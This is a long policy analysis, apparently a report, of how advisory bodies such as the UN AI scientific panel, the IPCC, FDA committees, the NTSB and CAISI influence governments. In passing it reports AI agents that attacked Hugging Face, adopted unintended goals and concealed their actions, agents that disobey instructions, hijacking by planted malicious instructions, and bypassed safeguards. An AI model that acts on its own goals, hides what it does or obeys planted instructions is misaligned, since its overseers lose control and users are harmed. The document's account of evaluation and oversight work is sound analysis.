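The UN chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Inquirer.

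The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because, it said, the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements.

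The United States had not forced a vote on the resolution six months earlier. It objected after the panel had members, although the panel's powers had not changed.

### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. A comprehensive report is due in 2027. Four months is very little time for 40 people who mostly meet online, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) acknowledges that the preliminary report covers only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks.

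Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals on their own) will obey instructions, and it found growing evidence that they sometimes do not. It also reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

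The panel describes the resulting difficulty for governments as an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may regulate a danger that never appears, and if they wait for firm evidence, that evidence may arrive too late. The panel recommended neither course. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations because these would politicise the panel's work, though the resolution left them little choice in any case.

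### What happened in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The programme listed in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the panel one hour on the first morning to present its report. Delegates then discussed four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divide between countries with and without it, safety, and human rights with human oversight. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first.

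The co-chairs' summary leans towards the governments. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it identifies four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, data and skills still determine who benefits, so investment and cooperation are essential.
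- Human rights, and above all the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The panel's findings on concentration are easy to recognise in this list, but its central warning about safeguards and its evidence on agents that disobey instructions are missing. Delegates held a session on safety, but it did not become an area of convergence. None of the four areas contains a prohibition, although in CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups wanted the summary to include some, for example on social scoring and on AI that makes chemical or biological weapons more dangerous.

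So the meeting presented the report to almost every government but didn't commit any of them to anything. Ressa had anticipated this problem in an interview published the day before, in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). She said the UN was the body that could deal with AI, but asked, "will its Member States move?"

### A brief on the Hugging Face incident

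The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish thematic briefs without waiting for the annual meeting. It published the first, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The brief explains that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had coincided outside a laboratory: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let it do so. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

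This document was much more pointed than anything from Geneva, and it tested the ban on prescribing policy. The panel drew on practices such as incident reporting in aviation, and one member, Qinghua Lu, said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". A government official would probably take that as a recommendation.

Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The brief gave ministers a fresh scientific account of the incident, but it did not cause the meeting, since a ministerial session takes more than two days to arrange. Nor did it bring the largest powers closer together. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed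 to drift toward global governance".

### Who may influence the panel

In negotiations over the resolution, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. This account comes from *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI and was therefore a party to the dispute.

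The developing countries had a reasonable case. Governments are more likely to use a report that answers their own questions, and a country with few AI researchers may not trust a panel it cannot influence. But a government with that influence could also use it to protect its companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which a separate AI Advisory Council would review the annual report and could add footnotes, so that readers would see the objections next to the experts' text. The Assembly did not create such a council or agree on rules of procedure, so the panel has to write its own rules.

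Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that it is unclear whether states can filter what the panel publishes. The preliminary report is clearer on this than they allow, since it includes a disclaimer that the panel had full discretion over the content. The UN has also said that it neither reviews nor approves the findings.

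Their other complaints are harder to dismiss. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' individual interests. It also presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, without showing where members disagreed. In The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa defended the search for consensus as caution. Caution is a good reason to leave weak claims out of the main findings, but not to hide a serious disagreement from a minister, who may need to know that the experts are split.

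Governments agreed much more readily that technology companies should not influence the panel. Yet by Oweke's count, four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. A company's employee may hesitate to sign a finding that could lead to regulation of their employer. But excluding such employees would leave the panel with less expertise, as it does at national institutes.

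It can be hard to tell influence from honest opinion. In September 2026, on the day the Hugging Face brief came out, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her job could make the remark sound self-serving, but The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* also quotes Ressa, who does not work for an AI company, making a similar point at the same event. Published declarations of interest would not settle Barral's motives, but they would let readers check for a pattern across the panel.

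Tucker and colleagues describe a subtler form of dependence. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Changing the membership would not solve this, because a panel that may only review existing research is limited by the gaps in that research, and nobody outside the companies has most of the data.

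### The climate panel's bargain

Governments have a role in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that they do not have in the AI panel. They help define the IPCC's questions, comment on drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists write the text and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. If a delegation objects to a sentence, the scientists defend it or rephrase it until the delegations accept it.

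In return, governments commit to the wording. In 2021, with oil exporters taking part, they approved the statement that it is "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet. A government that has accepted that sentence can hardly tell the next climate conference that the science is unsettled. The example also shows that government approval need not weaken a finding, at least where the evidence is overwhelming.

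Governments weaken the text more when a finding bears on who should pay. While editing a summary in Berlin in 2014, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by national income. Some governments feared that the categories would shape the coming negotiations over who had to cut emissions. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had deleted nearly three-quarters of his section of the summary. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

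Even after approving a report's findings, a government may later refuse to endorse them. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

The delay is real but easy to exaggerate. Oweke gives the length of an IPCC cycle as six to seven years, and the AI panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued over a six-year cycle, the length would double at least ten times, making the tasks at least a thousand times longer. But most of an IPCC cycle is spent assessing a vast literature and reviewing drafts. The final approval session takes a week or two, and the 1.5°C report took less than three years from request to publication.

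The veto is a bigger problem for AI than the delay. If the UN panel had needed line-by-line approval for its September brief, the United States, which had already voted against the panel, could have held up every sentence about OpenAI. The brief would probably have come out months later and without its main conclusion. Because the panel is independent, it can publish quickly and name a company, but it can't remind a reluctant government that its own delegates accepted the finding.

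### The safety report and the testers' network

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, falls between the two panels. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the experts who write the report decide its content. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit. The writers also published two shorter updates in late 2025 because yearly reports were already too infrequent.

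Bengio chairs this report and co-chairs the UN panel. At a session on the second edition, covered in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key new risk, and the UN panel stressed the same risk five months later. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw the two reports' shared list of risks as a sign of convergence. The overlap is weaker evidence of convergence than it appears, because the reports share a leader and review much of the same research. The UN panel does, however, have a much wider membership and a broader remit that covers AI's benefits as well as its risks.

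The network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a consultative forum for organizations that test AI models. Its members share research, compare testing methods, and try to agree on how to interpret the results. They have also run joint tests, including one in 2025 in which several institutes tested AI agents in different languages, partly to see whether the agents leaked sensitive information. The purpose was to improve the tests rather than to rank the models.

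No member of a consultative forum can oblige another to adopt a method or act on a result. The practical benefit is that members can use each other's findings. If the Japanese and British institutes test agents in the same way, a minister in Tokyo can use a British result without repeating the work. But a shared method does not give members access to models, and a member without access to a model cannot test it and share the results.

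### Does consultation without obligation change anything?

The record of 2026 strongly supports the sceptic's case. The Geneva meeting produced no commitments, and the list of agreed themes left out the panel's main warning. At a summit in Barbados in November, three years after Bletchley, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states only to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

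AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. But the UN's forums can't take much credit for the increase, because in the meantime more than a billion people had started using chatbots and AI agents had broken into government systems.

Better evidence comes from domestic law. According to Tanner and colleagues, the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, draw on both the International AI Safety Report and a state report. Participants in their discussion also said that the international report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. These were anonymous remarks at a private meeting, and they are weak evidence of how much the report mattered. Still, they suggest that consultation has some effect. Legislators who had already decided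 to act needed definitions and categories, and the international report already contained some.

A signed agreement is not a reliable sign that a forum will have more effect. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Speakers in the same discussion thought it was more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

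Consultation also helps governments that have no one to test AI systems for them. All 193 UN members received the preliminary report before the Geneva meeting, so delegates from small countries could read the same evidence as those from the United States or China. That may be why many governments value the forum even if it decides nothing. It has had much less effect on governments that don't want to act. The United States, for example, opposed the panel even though the panel could not make binding decisions.

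### Do states accept findings only because nothing follows?

Defenders of consultative forums sometimes answer sceptics that governments let scientists say uncomfortable things precisely because no obligation follows, and that governments would never have created a panel whose findings triggered rules. The history of resolution 79/325 fits this argument quite well, because the Assembly reached consensus on a panel that could not prescribe policy or discuss military AI, and it left the most contentious procedural questions open. The Berlin episode fits too, since governments fought hardest over the figures that seemed likely to affect their obligations.

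But governments have also accepted technical work with direct legal consequences, such as the IPCC's methods for counting emissions, which countries must use when they report under the Paris Agreement. A counting method is easier to accept than a finding about blame because it applies to every country and does not single one out in advance. States might similarly agree on how to report an AI incident, or how to measure whether an AI agent can escape its test environment, long before they agree on what to do about the company responsible.

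The absence of consequences does not guarantee acceptance either, as the American vote in February showed. A government may reasonably suspect that a harmless finding will later become the factual basis for a rule. Kratsios expressed this fear when he warned about "drift", and he has a point, because the resolution sends the Dialogue's work on towards a further UN review.

The second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, will test the argument better. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) suggests that the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, use the panel's work as a "scientific compass" for their consultations. That would make the findings more relevant than they were in Geneva, where they were given an hour, but it would also give governments a stronger motive to influence them. If the common understandings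 begin to quote the panel, delegations that were content to leave its text alone in 2026 may ask to see the next draft.

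## Influence without obligation, and how it is measured

An advisory body's influence is the difference between what the recipient of its advice did and what the recipient would have done without it. Nobody can observe what the recipient would have done, so any claim that an advisory body has influence rests on an estimate. For example, if the common understandings of 2027 quote the UN panel, the quotation will prove that a delegate read the panel's work, but governments might have agreed on the same priorities without it.

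It is easy to mistake agreement, citation or a good reputation for influence. A decision can match advice by coincidence, a recipient can cite advice to defend a choice it had already made, and advisers can be highly regarded by people who never act on their advice. A minister who had already privately decided to delay Kestrel could agree with the institute's finding, quote it in Parliament and praise the testers, even though the finding had no influence on the delay.

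Evidence that advice influenced its recipient is stronger when the recipient's earlier position is on record, that position changed after the advice arrived, and the change includes some detail the recipient probably would not have thought of alone. Dates by themselves show only the order of events.

### Why agreement misleads

Two parties can agree because they have read the same evidence. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, 2026). DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months (CFR, *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*). Neither needed the other's estimate to conclude that the model was some months behind. A minister whose decision matches a test report may likewise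 have seen the same scores elsewhere.

Advisers may also recommend what they expect the recipient to accept. If an institute wants Kestrel delayed by six months but thinks the minister will agree only to six weeks, it may ask for six weeks. The minister then follows the advice in full, and the two appear to agree perfectly even though they wanted different things. Advisers may instead ask for more than they need because they expect to be bargained down. Their recommendation would then be counted as a failure even though they got what they wanted.

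Recipients of an advisory body's findings often choose the questions it studies. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate the most capable Chinese models. When CAISI published its first such evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His approval is weak evidence that the testers persuaded him, because his department had good reason to expect a result it could use.

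### Drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve a drug, and is free to disregard the vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings that the agency's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with a later FDA action, 262 (88%) matched it.

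Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because committees usually vote yes and the FDA usually approves. In the 207 usable votes on new drugs, 71% were favourable, and the FDA eventually approved 78% of the drugs. If the FDA had picked that 78% at random, its decisions would still have matched the committees' votes about 62% of the time. The actual figure for new drugs was 88%, so votes and decisions are clearly related, but only the difference of about 26 percentage points needs explaining.

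One year after its advisory committees voted on new drugs, the FDA had followed 85% of favourable votes and 88% of unfavourable ones. By November 2022 it had approved 97% of the drugs that committees favoured, but had declined only 67% of those they opposed. The gap grew because companies whose drugs lost a vote could collect more data and try again. The median wait for approval was 700 days after an unfavourable vote, compared with 74 days after a favourable one. By then the committee's advice was often out of date, so approving a drug it had opposed did not necessarily mean overruling it.

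An earlier analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019) covered votes from 2008 to 2015 and followed each one for a year. According to Daval and colleagues, it found that the FDA went against its advisers 22% of the time, and that when they disagreed, the FDA was more often the stricter of the two. With the longer follow-up, the FDA was more often the more lenient. The studies differ in both the years they cover and how long they followed each vote, and a reader who saw only one could misjudge which side is more cautious.

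Neither figure covers the drugs that committees never saw. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Another study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees had reviewed over half of newly approved drugs in 2010 and only 6% in 2021. A regulator can keep its follow rate high by consulting its advisers less, particularly in cases where they might object. The 2026 review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* takes roughly this view, suggesting that the FDA uses committees for public legitimacy but avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. Daval and colleagues are more cautious. They say the decline may also reflect the cost of meetings, the pandemic, or the FDA becoming more selective.

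The wording of the question also matters. For two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, the FDA asked its committees whether to delay approval until further trials reported results. The committees voted for delay, and the FDA approved both drugs before the results arrived. Daval and colleagues count these as disagreements, but a committee may favour waiting for a trial without concluding that the drug is bad.

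Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the 88% agreement and cannot choose between them: the advisers persuade the FDA, they predict what it would have done anyway, or the FDA arranges the meeting to favour the outcome it wants. Close votes would offer a better test of influence. A drug that wins by seven votes to six probably has much the same evidence behind it as one that loses by six to seven, so if approvals rose sharply once a drug had a majority, the vote itself would be the most likely cause.

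The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 suggests that advisory votes matter even when the agency rejects them. The vote against the drug was almost unanimous, and the controversy over its approval damaged the FDA's reputation. Officials who remember the controversy have a reason to take the next negative vote seriously, or to avoid holding a vote.

### Fishing quotas

European fisheries ministers have a much worse record of following advice. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, recommends a maximum catch for many fish stocks, and ministers then bargain over the legal limits. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) collected about 3,000 EU quota decisions from 2001 to 2015, around half of which could be compared with ICES advice. Ministers exceeded the advice in about seven out of ten cases,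 and by an average of 20% of the recommended tonnage.

Between 2001 and 2015, the proportion of quotas set above the advice hardly changed, but the size of the excess fell from 33% to 7%. Counting only whether ministers followed the advice would therefore miss how much closer their quotas came to it.

The distance between the advice and the decision is a better measure of influence than the follow rate, but it still doesn't account for what would have been decided without the advice. Suppose last year's fishing quota was 20,000 tonnes, scientists recommend 10,000, and ministers settle on 12,000. In a follow rate, this counts as rejected advice. But if ministers would otherwise have kept the old quota, the advice has reduced the permitted catch by 8,000 tonnes. An adviser who asks for painful cuts can therefore have considerable influence despite a poor follow rate. A drug committee whose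 advice matches the FDA's decisions nine times in ten could have very little influence if the agency would have made the same decisions anyway.

Ministers also may not have become more willing to follow advice. Some stocks were recovering by 2015, and advice is easier to follow when it no longer includes deep cuts. In Carpenter and colleagues' data, the countries facing the largest recommended cuts also tended to exceed the advice by the most. They cite an older study, covering 1984 to 1992, that found good compliance only when scientists proposed small changes.

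The numbers depend partly on guesswork. ICES and EU law do not always divide the sea into the same areas, and the European Commission would not explain how it matches the two, so Carpenter and colleagues split the advice equally between the areas concerned. Two of the four researchers worked for the New Economics Foundation, a think tank that campaigned against quotas above scientific advice, but their data came from published regulations and ICES documents, which anyone can check.

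The think tank continued the count after 2015. New Economics Foundation's *Landing the blame* (2018) found that ministers had set seven of the twelve deep-sea quotas for 2019 and 2020 above the advice, although most of the quotas were lower than before. *Landing the blame* (2020), from the sixth and last year of the series, still criticised ministers for consistently exceeding the recommended limits.

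Ministers negotiate fishing quotas in private, so the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, inferred which countries had pushed for larger quotas from which countries received them. This method could unfairly blame a government that had argued for restraint and lost, but the foundation's *Landing the blame* (2019) reports that documents released under freedom of information law closely matched its rankings. *Fishing quotas and decision making in the EU*, by the economists Allard and Bergman, develops a more formal way to estimate each country's preferences from the final quotas. This helps to separate what a government wanted from the compromise it accepted. It can't fully isolate the effect of the scientific advice, because a government may already have lowered its demands after reading it.

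### Crash investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes to regulators, companies and others. It is entitled to a response from the transportation secretary but cannot order anyone to act. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) reports high acceptance rates for 1988 to 2008, all between 80.5% and 82.5%, with no change of more than half a percentage point from one year to the next. Results for individual years would probably vary more, so these may be running totals, in which a bad year would barely show.

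More recent numbers are harder to turn into a rate. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 131 recommendations issued in 2025, along with 67 closed with acceptable action and 9 with unacceptable action. Many of the closed recommendations date from earlier years, and the board counts a new recommendation once but a closed one once for each recipient, so 67 out of 131 is not an acceptance rate. Of the closures in those two categories, 88% were acceptable, but that figure excludes recommendations still awaiting action.

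The board also rates recipients' responses itself. Under NTSB's *Status Definitions*, it closes a recommendation as acceptable once the recipient's response indicates that it has completed the action. This is a sensible way to track which recommendations are still open, but it does not show that the recipient acted because of the board. An airline that had ordered new warning equipment before the recommendation could receive the same rating as one that had not considered it until then.

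Recipients differ widely around the average. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analysed 25 years of recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration and found that nearly a quarter ended in unacceptable action or were replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. The Federal Railroad Administration did far worse, acting on only 5 of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) in the magazine *Trains*.

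A single case can be more informative than these rates. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. In March the NTSB found that the airspace design posed an intolerable risk and issued urgent recommendations. By the board's account, the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. Because the advice was specific and the response quick, it is reasonable to conclude that the advice had influence, even though the account is the board's own and the secretary was under heavy pressure to act. The board's final report a year later contained 50 more recommendations. Six months after that, Homendy (2026) was still pressing for action on them in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*.

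### California's experts and SB 53

No comparable follow rates exist for advice on AI, where the bodies are new and there have been few decisions. But one important report can be compared with the law that followed it. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. The same month he asked three prominent academics to lead a working group on how the state should govern such models. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group released a draft in March 2025 and a final report on 17 June. Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, on 29 September.

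The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sets out eight principles and discusses what developers should disclose, but takes no position on any particular bill. The table compares its main proposals with the text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | Working group's report | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should disclose risks and how they reduce them | Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it | Adopted and strengthened |
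| Security | Developers should disclose how they protect unreleased model weights | The framework must cover this | Adopted |
| Tests before release | Disclosure should include outside testers' access, pay and freedom to publish | Large developers must summarise their risk assessments and the extent of outside involvement | Partly adopted |
| Outside evaluators | Outside assessment is essential, and evaluators need legal protection | Large developers must describe how they use outsiders, but need not use any; no legal protection for evaluators | Mostly left out |
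| Whistleblowers | The law should protect them | Bans retaliation and requires an anonymous internal channel at large developers | Adopted |
| Incidents | A reporting system should cover harm after release | Developers must report four kinds of critical incident, normally within 15 days | Adopted in a narrower form |
| Data and actual use | The public should know how developers obtain data and where people use models | Developers must state intended uses only | Mostly left out |
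| Thresholds | They should fit the policy's purpose and be adaptable | More than 10^26 computing operations in training; stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Compatible, but the principle implies no particular figure |

The opening findings of SB 53 provide the clearest evidence of influence. In them, the legislature praises the working group by name and repeats several of its principles almost word for word, which is too close a match to be a coincidence. One of these principles describes how policymakers can "align incentives" to protect consumers and recognise good safety practice.

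Bommasani and colleagues listed whistleblower protections, "third-party evaluations" and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency. The legislature copied the sentence into the act but removed the evaluations. The deletion was evidently deliberate, and it fits the rest of the act, which lets a developer comply by describing its use of outside assessors, however slight.

The source of the legal duties is harder to trace. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows that a senator introduced SB 53 on 7 January, before the draft report, and that the Senate passed it on 28 May, before the final report. But a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) attributes the duties to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports to amendments that the Assembly made on 5 September, eleven weeks after the final report. This timing supports the view that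 the working group influenced those duties.

Some requirement for transparency about safety practices might well have passed without the experts. The vetoed SB 1047 had already aimed at this, three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and several large developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the act acknowledges. It is also hard to interpret what legislators left out. The state already had a separate law on disclosing training data, so they may have omitted that subject because they considered it settled.

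*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that SB 53 adopts key elements of the report. That conclusion is fair, and the copied text shows that the report did more than precede the bill. The most likely reason for the connection is Newsom's veto. Legislators who had just lost one bill had good reason to base the next one on principles from the governor's own experts, whether or not the report's evidence changed anyone's mind about AI. The report would then have been influential partly because it indicated what he would sign.

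### CAISI and the Chinese models

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Its most serious results concerned security. In simulations, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them.

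Restrictions on DeepSeek began before CAISI's evaluation, so the evaluation did not prompt the first ones. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking access on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies* reports that in March, parts of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, told their staff that DeepSeek was banned on government devices. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* says the department had reportedly drafted wider rules on Chinese open models by that summer.

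The reasons given for the July order differ from CAISI's main findings. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists DeepSeek's servers in China, Chinese law on access to company infrastructure, the collection of users' data, and security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* cites the security company NowSecure, not CAISI, for the flaws. The department's concerns listed in MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* overlap slightly with CAISI's findings because they include inaccurate, biased or harmful output. CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did, but many others had also noticed the censorship.

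CAISI could have had an effect out of public view. The order followed a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that reviews risks in government technology, but the council does not publish its recommendations, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). Neither the defence order nor the intelligence order against DeepSeek gives reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The public record therefore shows only the sequence of events, not whether CAISI influenced them. Evidence that the council's recommendation relied on the hijacking tests would change the verdict.

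On 23 July, the day before the order, CAISI (2026) and Britain's AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment can't have prompted the council's recommendation. A company has 30 days to respond to such a recommendation before officials may act on it, so the council must have decided about DeepSeek by late June, before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July.

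The Decoder reports that the release of Kimi K3, along with staff changes in the White House, helped officials who wanted tighter restrictions regain influence. The joint assessment of the model does not seem to have contributed to this. It was in one respect reassuring, because it found the model well below the best American ones at cyberattacks.

Commerce can act on such findings, as it showed in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had also considered putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to obtain a licence to use their software. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight* reports that officials who feared the effect on innovation got this and other proposals shelved. CAISI's evaluation, despite its alarming security results, evidently did not outweigh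 those concerns.

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees urged Congress to go further and ban all Chinese models from federal systems. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they also wanted the government to get better at assessing vulnerabilities in foreign models. CAISI already has that task, so the chairmen apparently wanted more testing than it had provided. Congress has not enacted their proposals.

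### British findings and repairs to products

Influence is easiest to trace when a tester reports a specific fault and the developer repairs it. In September 2025 OpenAI described fixes it had made to its safeguards after AISI reported ways to bypass the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. This is OpenAI's own account, and its staff might have found some of the faults later. But OpenAI identifies the tester, the product and the repair, which is much more detail than the American record on DeepSeek provides.

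The Kimi K3 assessment had no such visible result. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. A developer could respond by strengthening the safeguards, but anyone with the model's weights can try to remove those safeguards, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment. CAISI updated the assessment on 12 August without recording any change to the model.

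An effect on a British regulator would be even harder to find, because Britain has no regulator for advanced models that could act on AISI's findings. A financial or medical regulator could use them within its own field. But AISI does not name most of the models it reports on, so outsiders may be unable to tell when a finding has led to a repair or a warning.

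## Duties to answer advice

A British minister can legally leave an AISI report unread. A duty to respond removes that freedom by requiring the recipient to deal with the advice in a set way. Such duties have four levels of strength.

1. The recipient must consider the advice before deciding, and can then decide as it likes.
2. The recipient must reply by a deadline and state what it intends to do.
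3. The recipient must comply or explain: it either follows the advice or justifies its refusal to someone who judges the justification.
4. The advice binds the recipient unless the recipient rejects it in time.

A duty only to consider advice is the easiest to evade, because outsiders can't tell whether an official has read it.

### A precedent for each strength

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, a group of experts that recommends carbon budgets, which are caps on the country's emissions over five years. Before setting a budget, the minister must obtain the committee's advice and take it into account. Under this duty to consider, the minister decides how much weight the advice deserves, so a court would rarely do more than check that he had considered it. A minister who sets a budget at a different level from the recommended one must also publish the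 reasons.

Governments set the first six carbon budgets in line with the committee's advice, so they never had to publish reasons for departing from it. They have been much slower to adopt the policies needed to meet the budgets. The committee reports to Parliament on those policies every year, and the government's only duty is to lay a response before Parliament by 15 October.

When the US National Transportation Safety Board sends the transportation secretary a recommendation, the secretary has 90 days to answer in writing. The answer must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for what it accepts and reasons for what it refuses. Most of the board's recommendations end in action that it finds acceptable, but the law sets a deadline only for the reply, so a secretary who replies on time and promises a new rule within two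 years still complies if the rule takes ten. The duty applies only to the secretary, although the board also sends many recommendations to airlines, railways and manufacturers.

The European Systemic Risk Board works by "comply or explain". The EU set it up in 2010, after the financial crisis, to watch for threats to the financial system as a whole. It can address recommendations to governments and financial supervisors, as it did in 2019 when it urged six countries to do more about risky mortgage lending. The recipient must report what it has done and justify any inaction. The American secretary also has to give reasons, but the European board must report inadequate ones to the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit. The board can't fine anyone, but the prospect of defending a weak excuse in front of other finance ministers may be enough to make a minister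 act.

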